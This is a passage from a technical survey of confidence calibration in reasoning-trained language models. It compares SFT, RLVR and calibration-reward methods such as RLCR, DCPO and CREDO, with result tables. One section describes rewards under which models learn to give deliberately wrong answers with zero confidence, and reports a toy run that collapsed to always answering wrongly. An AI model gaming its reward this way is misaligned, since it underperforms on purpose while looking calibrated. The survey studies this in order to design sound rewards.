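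A model can reasonably be almost certain on a training question it always gets right, but it becomes overconfident if that certainty carries over to questions it gets wrong. Ma and colleagues argue that this will happen, because a model's probabilities change smoothly between similar questions while the correct answer can change abruptly. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off, and tested it on the 2024 AIME. Mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a version of ECE that counts only overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

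It is unclear which measure of confidence these figures describe. Ma and colleagues define token-based confidence as the product of all token probabilities in a response, but that product could not average 0.88 over full solutions to competition problems, so the figures may refer to stated confidence.

### Supervised fine-tuning and RLVR

The most direct comparison for the answer-token probability is in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, largely at Amazon, fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3 in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learned to output the correct label immediately. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it wrote a trace first and earned a reward if the label was correct. Each run used 500 examples, either common-sense questions from CommonsenseQA or prompts from OpenAI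 Moderation that the model had to classify as safe or unsafe.

| Dataset and model size | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: SFT | Accuracy: RLVR | ECE: before | ECE: SFT | ECE: RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, 1.7 billion | 67.5% | 68.6% | 73.7% | 0.299 | 0.074 | 0.244 |
| CommonsenseQA, 8 billion | 80.5% | 81.3% | 83.8% | 0.168 | 0.060 | 0.148 |
| OpenAI Moderation, 1.7 billion | 82.2% | 83.7% | 87.8% | 0.162 | 0.035 | 0.122 |
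| OpenAI Moderation, 8 billion | 81.8% | 88.1% | 88.8% | 0.173 | 0.039 | 0.107 |

Each model was also tested on a second dataset of the same kind that it had not trained on. SFT gave a lower ECE than RLVR in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. RLVR still lowered ECE from its level before fine-tuning in all 12, so by this measure it did not damage calibration.

That improvement in calibration came from higher accuracy, since the models' mean confidence barely changed. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On CommonsenseQA, this sum was between 97% and 98% before RLVR and between 98% and 99% afterwards.

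To find out why, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the models before fine-tuning. Depending on the model and dataset, between 94.6% and 99.9% of responses gave their label a probability above 0.99. They conclude that RLVR cannot improve calibration because there are no calibrated responses to reinforce. But a reward that depends only on correctness would not favour calibrated responses even if they existed. The lack of such responses matters more for methods that reward calibration.

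In another test, the team chose questions that the model answered with near-certainty and replaced each trace with one that was written for a different question and led to a different label. The model switched to the borrowed trace's label in 92% to 100% of cases, usually with a probability close to 1. The label's probability therefore reflected the trace's conclusion, even when the trace was about something else. This test demonstrates implicit answer conditioning more drastically than hiding the answer in a trace does.

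The comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the SFT models answered directly while the RLVR models wrote a reasoning trace. SFT also used log loss, which favours calibrated probabilities. Separating these influences would require an SFT model that reasons or an RLVR model that answers directly.

### Stated confidence compared with non-reasoning models

Reasoning models look better calibrated when judged by the confidence they state. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with instruction-tuned counterparts from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two sets contained factual questions, and the other four were the mathematical and non-mathematical subsets of SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro, two difficult multiple-choice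 exams. Every model had to solve the problem, reason about its confidence, and then choose one of ten levels, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)".

The reasoning model had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The factual questions are the most informative, because reasoning did little for accuracy there and sometimes reduced it. These are results for NonambigQA, a set of factual questions without ambiguous wording:

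| Non-reasoning → reasoning model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 64.0% → 57.0% | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 51.1% → 45.2% | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 |

All three reasoning models were less accurate but better calibrated, so their stated confidence must have fallen by more than their accuracy. Adding accuracy and ECE as before suggests that mean confidence fell by about 13, 11 and 7 percentage points. On TriviaQA, more than 80% of Qwen2.5's answers had one of the top two confidence levels. R1-Distill-Qwen's confidence varied more but was rarely below 55%. Wang and colleagues, in their study of confidence priors, found that reasoning models' stated confidence is so concentrated that it hinders later training for calibration.

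In the three exceptions, the non-reasoning model had the higher AUROC. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the answer options. A non-reasoning model typically gave a confidence of 95% if its result appeared among the options. If not, it chose the nearest option and gave 85%. These two values were enough to rank answers fairly well, but both were usually too high.

The count of 33 may overstate the evidence. The results for two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical to three decimal places on every dataset, probably because of a copying error. This also weakens the comparison of Qwen3 with and without thinking, which would otherwise be the best control for differences in training.

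### Slow thinking as an explanation

Yoon and colleagues credit the improvement to exploring alternatives, checking results and backtracking, which they call *slow thinking*. They tested this by editing R1-Distill-Qwen's traces and asking the model for its answer and confidence again. They used GPT-4.1 to rewrite the traces for two of the edits.

| Trace shown to the model | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE | NonambigQA: AUROC |
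|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without phrases such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Only the steps that support the final answer | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the explicit reasoning about confidence from the trace changed little. Removing the alternatives and reversals did not lower accuracy, but it raised ECE and left the model about as overconfident as it was without any trace. The remaining one-sided argument still helped to rank the answers.

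After expressions of doubt were removed, the model's stated confidence on TriviaQA was almost always either 95% or 65%. These values separated right from wrong answers better than the original values did, but they were less accurate as probabilities.

The benefit does not depend on reinforcement learning. When Yoon and colleagues put three R1-Distill-Qwen traces in the prompt as examples, instruction-tuned models also stated their confidence more accurately. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. R1-Distill-Qwen learned by supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning-trained model. The 33 comparisons therefore mostly measure the effect of long, exploratory traces, whatever training produced them.

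### Separating reinforcement learning from training on traces

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, compared the stages of training more directly. At each of two sizes, they tested an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model, an R1-Distill model fine-tuned on reasoning traces, and a model made by training that R1-Distill model further with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning models were DeepCoder (14 billion parameters), trained on programming, and Skywork-OR1 (32 billion), trained on mathematics and code. The table shows accuracy, followed by the ECE of stated confidence.

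| | Instruction-tuned | Fine-tuned on traces | With further reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, 14 billion | 35.8%, 0.469 | 54.0%, 0.244 | 56.1%, 0.225 |
| GPQA Diamond, 32 billion | 39.4%, 0.411 | 62.6%, 0.217 | 63.6%, 0.174 |
| SuperGPQA, 14 billion | 29.3%, 0.514 | 40.7%, 0.386 | 41.4%, 0.378 |
| SuperGPQA, 32 billion | 31.2%, 0.446 | 48.1%, 0.352 | 50.4%, 0.298 |

Fine-tuning on traces accounts for most of the improvement, and on these two science benchmarks it worked mainly by raising accuracy. Zeng and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with a further gain in calibration. In the 14-billion-parameter model, this gain was small and came from better answers, since accuracy plus ECE barely changed (from 0.784 to 0.786 on GPQA). The 32-billion-parameter model became less confident while its accuracy rose slightly, and the sum fell from 0.843 to 0.810 on GPQA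 and from 0.833 to 0.802 on SuperGPQA.

Yoon and colleagues tested the same 32-billion-parameter pair. On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, reinforcement learning improved both the Brier score (from 0.305 to 0.275) and AUROC (from 0.537 to 0.593). On factual questions, ECE rose slightly, from 0.042 to 0.052 on TriviaQA and from 0.195 to 0.219 on NonambigQA. However, Zeng and colleagues found that ECE fell from 0.702 to 0.624 on SimpleQA, so the effect of reinforcement learning on calibration for factual questions is uncertain.

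Small reasoning models did worse than instruction-tuned models on the factual sets used by Zeng and colleagues, partly because they hardly ever declined to answer. On SimpleQA and FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts, the 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model declined 2,492 times. The version fine-tuned on traces declined 76 times, and the one with further reinforcement learning declined 63 times. On the questions that only the reasoning models attempted, these two were right 3.7% and 3.2% of the time, with an ECE of 0.717 and 0.653. A reward that does not penalize errors encourages such guesses, but the smaller models were already willing to guess after supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that they learned this from the traces.

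Larger models did better. DeepSeek-R1 also declined to answer less often than DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model. But on the factual questions both attempted, R1 was more accurate (34.6% against 27.5%) and had a lower ECE (0.317 against 0.496). Wei and colleagues had found that o1 declined more often than the non-reasoning GPT-4o, so reasoning training does not always make models decline less often.

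### Stated confidence as a summary of alternatives

The editing experiment suggests that a model bases its stated confidence on the alternatives in its trace. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) tested this idea with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on 270 open-ended questions. They controlled the length of the trace by cutting it off at a set number of tokens or adding "Wait," when the model began to end it early. For comparison, they sampled ten short answers without reasoning, grouped them by meaning and computed the entropy of the groups, called *semantic entropy*, which is low when the answers agree.

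| | Factual: accuracy | Factual: AUROC | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no trace | 51% | 0.66 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence, 200-token trace | 53% | 0.84 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy, ten short answers | 47% | 0.89 | 25% | 0.86 |

On factual questions, a 200-token reasoning trace made stated confidence much more informative but hardly changed accuracy. The trace used about as many tokens as the ten short answers. In mathematics, stated confidence needed about 3,500 tokens to come close to semantic entropy. The two methods also score different answers. Semantic entropy applies to the most common short answer, which was usually wrong in mathematics.

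These results concern ranking, meaning whether the model is more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones. Across all the questions, longer reasoning lowered mean confidence in wrong answers only to about 80%, while confidence in correct answers stayed near 95%. The model separated the two better but was still far too confident in the wrong ones.

Podolak and Verma then gave the traces to a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, which listed the candidate answers mentioned in each trace and estimated which one R1-Distill-Qwen would choose. For example, if a trace switched from Cambridge to London and back as Charles Babbage's birthplace, GPT-4o-mini might give Cambridge 90% and London 10%. The entropy of these estimates predicted errors about as well as R1-Distill-Qwen's own confidence after 3,400 tokens (AUROC 0.841 versus 0.851).

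Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden sense of its own uncertainty that it can report directly, and must explore possible answers first. On this view, stated confidence works like an informal vote among the answers considered in a single trace. Each of these answers depends on the text before it, whereas separate samples are independent of each other. A trace that never considers the right answer can therefore end with high confidence in a wrong one, even if other traces would have reached the right one.

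The evidence for this view is good but incomplete. The reader's scores and the model's were about equally useful, but their rank correlation was only 0.57. Poor confidence estimates without a trace also don't prove that the model lacks the information. R1-Distill-Qwen learned to reason before every answer, so skipping the trace takes it outside the conditions it was trained on. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* found signs of eventual correctness within the first few tokens of a solution, so the information may be present in the model before the model can express it.

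### More reasoning effort

Yoon and colleagues found that forcing models to reason longer by adding "Wait," did not reliably improve the calibration of their stated confidence. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead used the developers' own settings to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. They used five datasets and asked the models for a confidence from 0 to 100.

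Averaged over the two models, more reasoning effort improved calibration where it substantially improved accuracy. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5 points, which suggests that mean confidence also rose by about five points. On SimpleQA, where models can rarely recover a missing fact by thinking longer, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose by much more.

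Mei and colleagues then looked only at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these is zero, so ECE equals the mean stated confidence. From low to high effort, this confidence rose by seven percentage points for o3-mini and two for Claude. Extra reasoning therefore made both models surer of answers that remained wrong. There is no matching figure for questions the models always got right, where confidence may have risen just as much. If it did, overconfidence would have grown without making right and wrong answers harder to tell apart by their stated confidence.

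The claim that models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning holds for persistent errors and for SimpleQA, but not for average calibration. GPT-5's ECE on *ConfidenceBench* stays nearly constant across effort levels, which also suggests that the effect is not universal.

Trace length is also distinct from reasoning effort. Zeng and colleagues found that, at a fixed setting, longer traces went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence on science questions, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1. Harder questions produce longer traces, so this pattern does not show how more reasoning on the same question would affect accuracy or confidence.

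Hiremath and Hiremath propose that reasoning improves calibration up to some budget and harms it beyond that, because a model commits to an early hypothesis and keeps collecting support for it. Their experiment with trick questions does not support this. Their ECE figures are impossibly low, but even taken at face value, they rose from 0.044 without reasoning to 0.104 with brief reasoning, then fell to 0.050 and 0.015 as the budget increased. This is nearly the reverse of the predicted U-shaped curve. The experiment also used an instruction-tuned Llama, so its results are weak evidence about reasoning-trained models.

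### A second pass that criticizes the trace

Mei and colleagues also tried to correct overconfidence after the model had answered. They gave the finished trace to a fresh instance of the same model and asked it to assess the original answer without proposing a new one. They asked it either to reason about its uncertainty (a neutral prompt) or to find flaws (a critical prompt). In the strictest version, they asked it to find flaws without showing it the confidence stated the first time.

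In one example, a model answered with 75% confidence that an artwork Jasper Johns commissioned from Richard Serra dated from 1961. The correct year was 1969. The critical pass flagged the trace's reliance on rough biographical guesses and lowered the confidence to 20%.

On three difficult datasets, the neutral prompt slightly increased average ECE, while the two critical prompts reduced it, most of all on SimpleQA. Hiding the earlier confidence made assessments more cautious, which helped on hard questions but slightly worsened ECE on the easier StrategyQA. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini improved with the critical prompts, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its scores between 0.90 and 0.95 nearly doubled.

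The difference between prompts fits the idea that confidence depends on which alternatives and objections are in the text. A neutral reader of a one-sided trace sees mostly support for the answer, while a request for flaws adds reasons against it. But asking for flaws may also lower confidence in every answer, right or wrong, which would reduce ECE in an overconfident model without improving its ability to recognize errors. Mei and colleagues measured only calibration error, so their results do not distinguish the two effects.

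### Reconciling the results

The most visible conflict, between the favourable results of Yoon and colleagues and the unfavourable ones of Mei and colleagues, arises largely because the two studies used different baselines. Yoon and colleagues asked whether reasoning models were better calibrated than non-reasoning ones, while Mei and colleagues tested only reasoning models and so measured them against perfect calibration. Both results can hold for the same model. On NonambigQA, for example, GLM-Z1's ECE of 0.209 is lower than GLM-4's but still large.

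The choice of questions matters just as much, because models' stated confidence falls too little as questions get harder. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 had an ECE of 0.082 on GPQA, where it was right 69% of the time, and 0.324 on SimpleQA, where it was right 30% of the time. Its accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on SimpleQA, but its mean confidence was only about 15 points lower. Mei and colleagues also found that ECE rose as accuracy fell for all four of their models, though the relationship was weakest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A low ECE on an easy benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model will be well calibrated on a hard one.

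Yaldiz and colleagues found very little doubt where others found some because they used a different confidence signal. Implicit answer conditioning hides the other answers considered in a trace, whereas a stated confidence can take them into account. Results on one signal therefore do not carry over to the other.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, the wording of a reasoning trace varies only weakly with difficulty. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) had Gemini-2.5-Flash rate how decisive each step of a trace sounded, from 0 to 1. To estimate internal confidence, they restarted the reasoning model at up to 20 steps in each trace, sampled ten continuations, and counted how many agreed with the original step.

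| | Accuracy | Decisiveness of wording | Agreement among continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, AIME | 62.8% | 0.834 | 0.734 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, Humanity's Last Exam | 6.3% | 0.680 | 0.653 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 86.9% | 0.753 | 0.787 |
| QwQ-32B, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.2% | 0.545 | 0.700 |

QwQ's accuracy fell by 76 percentage points between the two datasets, while its decisiveness fell by 0.21 and its agreement by 0.09. Its individual steps stayed fairly consistent even when nine out of ten final answers were wrong. Neither score estimates the probability that the final answer is correct, so their differences from accuracy are not calibration errors.

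Gani and colleagues mainly asked whether a model's wording matches its internal confidence, rather than whether either matches the truth. They found that reasoning training did not by itself improve the match, and prompts designed to improve it in ordinary models mostly failed in reasoning models. The size of the mismatch also depended on how they estimated internal confidence. For QwQ, the average was 0.81 with a method based on hidden states, 0.69 with token probabilities and 0.76 with repeated continuations.

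## Training with rewards for calibrated confidence

Plain reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) doesn't reward a model for stating its confidence accurately, so several research groups have made the reward depend on the stated confidence as well. Some calibration rewards give a model an incentive to answer incorrectly on purpose, so researchers have to choose the formula carefully.

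### Proper scoring rules and the RLCR reward

A scoring rule turns a stated confidence q and an outcome c (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one) into a penalty. The rule is *proper* if a forecaster who believes the chance of success is p gets the lowest expected penalty by stating q = p. The squared error (q − c)², whose average is the Brier score, is proper. So is log loss, which is −ln q for a correct answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The absolute error |q − c| is not proper. Its expected value, p + q(1 − 2p), is linear in q, so a forecaster who believes an answer has a 70% chance of being right minimizes the expected penalty by stating 100%.

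Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error from the usual reward for correctness. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), gives each response the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

A correct answer earns 0.9975 at a confidence of 95% and 0.64 at 40%. A wrong answer earns −0.9025 at 95% and −0.16 at 40%. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

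E[R] = p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The expected reward is therefore highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p, the probability that its answer is correct. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model still has an incentive to choose the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.36, and one with a 30% chance has 0.09. Damani and colleagues prove both properties as their main theorem.

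The reward also has a practical interpretation, which *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) derives. Suppose a user accepts an answer only if its confidence is at least t, and scores c − t for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. Adding up this score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

∫₀^q (c − t) dt = cq − q²/2

This is exactly half the RLCR reward, so RLCR suits a developer who does not know which threshold users will choose and treats all thresholds as equally likely.

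### Rewards that favour wrong answers

A model can get a perfect calibration score by giving a nonsensical answer with zero confidence. The table shows the expected reward under three formulas when the model reports its confidence honestly (q = p).

| Chance that the answer is right | RLCR | Correctness minus log loss | Squared error only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
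| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 | −0.09 |

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer minus the log loss, a model that attempts a question with a 0.5 chance of success and reports that confidence scores 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, on average. This is worse than the 0 it would get for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. If the reward is only the negative squared error, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores better on average than any attempt that is not certain to succeed.

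Damani and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for more accurate answers to always receive at least as high an expected reward. If a correct answer receives a bonus λ, and S(q, c) is a proper penalty for stating confidence q when correctness is c (1 or 0), the condition is S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every probability p of being correct. For squared error, this difference is 1 − 2p, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For log loss, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite bonus is enough.

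The problem appeared in a toy task. Qwen2.5-7B was given up to five draws from a distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was always wrong, and report zero confidence. After training with log loss, the model answered −1 nearly every time, with a perfect ECE and Brier score but zero accuracy. After training with RLCR, it was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02.

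The log version did not collapse when trained on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. However, every HotpotQA test question came with the paragraphs needed to answer it, so a tendency to give up on harder questions might not have shown up in the results.

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found such a tendency in Qwen2.5-3B. They randomly removed two source paragraphs from each HotpotQA question, then compared accuracy by difficulty.

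| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the squared error makes giving up worthwhile whenever p is below 0.5. With log loss, the break-even point is about 0.65, and accuracy fell correspondingly further. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult math problems, both rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero. On the original HotpotQA, the log version lost only one percentage point, consistent with Damani and colleagues' result.

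Tan and colleagues also extend the theory to rewards whose bonus for correctness varies with confidence. Such a reward must be proper, and at zero confidence it must give a correct answer at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR just meets this second condition, since both earn 0. Many other formulas meet it, and they differ in whether they penalize overconfidence or underconfidence more heavily. The models' average errors mostly shifted in the expected direction. But one formula that heavily penalizes overconfidence reduced accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems to 33%, compared with 53% when training rewarded only correctness. That formula never makes a wrong answer worthwhile, so a sound optimum doesn't guarantee that training will get close to it.

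### Results on Qwen2.5-7B

In their main experiments, Damani and colleagues started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. The model wrote a reasoning trace, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty, and finally a confidence between 0 and 1. They trained one set of models on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, two thirds of which lacked one or both of the relevant paragraphs, and another on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

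They compared RLCR with three confidence scores for a model trained by plain RLVR: its stated confidence, the average probability of its answer tokens, and the output of a separate classifier. The classifier was a second 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to judge the RLVR model's finished responses. Each cell gives AUROC, then ECE.

| | Trained on HotpotQA: HotpotQA | Trained on HotpotQA: six other datasets | Trained on mathematics: mathematics | Trained on mathematics: five other datasets |
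|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 0.54, 0.53 | 0.54, 0.40 | 0.56, 0.39 | 0.53, 0.45 |
| RLVR, stated confidence | 0.50, 0.37 | 0.50, 0.46 | 0.47, 0.26 | 0.52, 0.49 |
| RLVR, answer probability | 0.72, 0.36 | 0.60, 0.42 | 0.52, 0.26 | 0.52, 0.43 |
| RLVR, separate classifier | 0.66, 0.07 | 0.58, 0.24 | 0.78, 0.10 | 0.55, 0.33 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.69, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.21 | 0.67, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.25 |

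RLVR and RLCR were almost equally accurate, with 63.0% versus 62.1% on HotpotQA and 72.9% versus 72.7% on mathematics. The RLVR model stated a confidence near 100% for almost every HotpotQA answer, so its ECE of 0.37 matches its error rate.

The answer probability ranked HotpotQA answers better than RLCR did, but implicit answer conditioning made it much too high. Rescaling could have corrected much of this error, but Damani and colleagues did not compare RLCR with a rescaled probability. RLCR's advantage is clearer on unfamiliar questions, where RLCR also ranked answers better.

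On mathematics, the classifier matched RLCR's ECE and ranked answers much better, but it requires a second large model and did worse on the other datasets. RLCR's calibration error on those datasets was still large, with an ECE of 0.21 after training on HotpotQA and 0.25 after training on mathematics.

Most of the gain came from the reward and not from the written analysis of uncertainty. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09. Asking the RLVR model for the same analysis only reduced its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34.

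For mathematics, Damani and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model on 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1 before RLCR. This raised AUROC on mathematics to 0.78 and lowered ECE to 0.08, but accuracy on the other datasets fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone. The model often found the right answer in its trace and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

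RLCR was less effective on Qwen3-8B, where it lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 0.36 to 0.23. Most of the later criticism of RLCR also comes from experiments on Qwen3 models.

### What the stated confidence refers to

The model states q after writing one trace and one answer, so the ideal value is the chance that this answer is right given the question and the trace:

q*(x, r, a) = P(c = 1 | x, r, a)

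Averaging this over all the responses the model might give to the question yields P(c = 1 | x), the expected accuracy.

A model's average confidence on a question need not equal its expected accuracy on that question, because the model cannot tell some questions apart. If every question in a large set looks like the A/B/C example and the marginals are calibrated, the right confidences average 0.455 over responses. That average is correct for the whole set, but the expected accuracy on any one question is one of the three marginals.

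Damani and colleagues tested whether RLCR's confidences were consistent. When they kept the trace and answer fixed and sampled the uncertainty analysis several times, the stated confidence usually varied little. It varied more when they sampled whole new responses to the same question, as it should if the confidence depends on the solution.

RLCR was also tested for contradictions between its confidences in different answers to the same question. Only one of several different answers can be right, so the model's average confidences in them should add up to no more than 1. A model that gives Paris 0.7 in some responses and Lyon 0.6 in others contradicts itself. On HotpotQA, the sums for RLCR clustered around 1. On unfamiliar datasets they often exceeded 1, though by less than the sums for RLVR. Weighting votes by RLCR's confidence was more accurate than plain voting on average over seven datasets,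 so the scores carry information beyond how often responses agree.

### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma and colleagues argue that a combined reward like RLCR's creates a conflict between accuracy and calibration. Confident responses are usually right more often than hesitant ones, so making right responses more likely also raises the model's average confidence. If the model is already overconfident, calibrating it requires lowering that average. They prove that in this case the gradients for the two aims, the directions in which training would change the model for each, partly oppose each other.

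However, the proof assumes that accuracy is fixed when deriving how to improve calibration. Suppose that 40% of responses are right, with a mean confidence of 0.95 in right responses and 0.85 in wrong ones. Mean confidence is then 0.89, or 0.49 above accuracy. If training raises accuracy to 50% by making right responses more likely, mean confidence rises to 0.90 but the gap narrows to 0.40. In general, such a shift cannot raise mean confidence by more than it raises accuracy, because confidence in right and wrong responses cannot differ by more than 1. The proof doesn't contradict the RLCR theorem, which describes the best possible model, not how training approaches it.

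A combined reward can also reinforce mistaken reasoning. RLCR applies a single score to the whole response, including the reasoning. If every response to a question is wrong, the one with the lowest confidence gets the highest reward, so training reinforces its reasoning as well as its low confidence.

Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, avoids this by scoring the two parts separately. The reasoning and answer tokens receive the ordinary reward for correctness. The confidence tokens receive

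R_conf = −|q − t|, where t = λ · (share of the group's responses that are right) + (1 − λ) · c

The group is the set of responses that GRPO samples for one question. The fraction of them that are correct is a less noisy target than the single outcome c. Without the separation, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258.

The theoretical support for this reward is weaker than the results. Ma and colleagues prove that the average confidence on a question will equal expected accuracy, but their proof assumes a proper scoring rule, and, as Tan and colleagues point out, DCPO's reward is not one. For example, if λ = 0.5 and 70% of a model's responses to a question are right, the target is 0.85 for right responses and 0.35 for wrong ones. If the model cannot tell which ones are right, it minimizes its expected absolute error by stating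 the median target, 0.85, every time, which is higher than its 70% accuracy.

A squared error would make the model state 0.7, but a mixed target still leaves it unclear what the confidence refers to. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* proves that the best confidence under such a target is a weighted average of the chance that this response is right and the expected accuracy on the question. With equal weights and groups of eight, a response that is 90% likely to be right, on a question with an expected accuracy of 60%, should get 0.77. Confidence set this way is correct on average across responses, but 0.77 is too low for this one.

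### Confidence that stays on a few values

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model actually produces. In their study of confidence priors, Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and Olmo3-7B stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses before this training. They prove that the gradient for each value is proportional to how often the model states it:

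gradient for value i = π_i · (u_i − ū)

where π_i is the probability of stating value i, u_i is its expected reward and ū is the average reward. Suppose that an answer has a 50% chance of being right, but the model states 0.95 in 99% of cases and 0.5 in the rest. The gradient towards 0.5 is then only 0.002. If the model stated the two values equally often, the gradient would be about 0.051, or 25 times as large.

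Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its ECE but did not raise its AUROC, because the model mainly shifted probability among a few common confidence values. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a more complete failure in a lightly tuned run of 437 steps with a similar reward, where Qwen3-14B's mean confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. However, a model that starts with high confidence can still learn to vary it. Judging by its accuracy and ECE, the base Qwen2.5-7B that Damani and colleagues used had a mean confidence of about 0.93 on HotpotQA, and after RLCR training, it used the whole confidence range.

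Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses per question and replace each stated confidence with the average of the question's success rate and the response's correctness. They select equal numbers of responses for each confidence value, since 61% of the values would otherwise be 0 or 1. The model learns the new confidence from all the responses but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

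Starting RLCR from this model lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions, and improved AUROC and accuracy. ECE fell for all five reinforcement-learning methods tested, including DCPO, which scores confidence separately, so separate scoring evidently does not solve the clustering problem.

CREDO, the method in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, avoids sampled numbers altogether. It reserves two tokens, H and L, which the model never needs for ordinary text, and computes the confidence from their probabilities at a fixed place after the answer:

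q = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L))

This q can take any value between 0 and 1. It also changes smoothly with the model's weights, so training can reduce the squared error (q − t)² directly, as in ordinary regression, without relying on the model to sample a better number by chance. The random variation in a sampled number also adds to the squared error. If a model alternates between 0.6 and 1.0 when it should state 0.8, the average is right but the expected squared error rises by 0.04.

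In one run on mathematics with Qwen3-8B, CREDO reached an accuracy of 75.3% and an ECE of 0.094. Over three runs, RLCR averaged 68.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.159, and DCPO averaged 72.2% and 0.217. CREDO also gave users 372 usable thresholds, compared with 15 for RLCR and 22 for DCPO.

CREDO's higher accuracy comes from a separate feature of its training, which gives more weight to responses whose outcome differs most from the model's confidence. Without this weighting, its accuracy was 72.1%, about the same as DCPO's. One drawback is that the confidence does not appear in the text, so software must read it from the model's token probabilities.

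### Using the reasoning as a further signal

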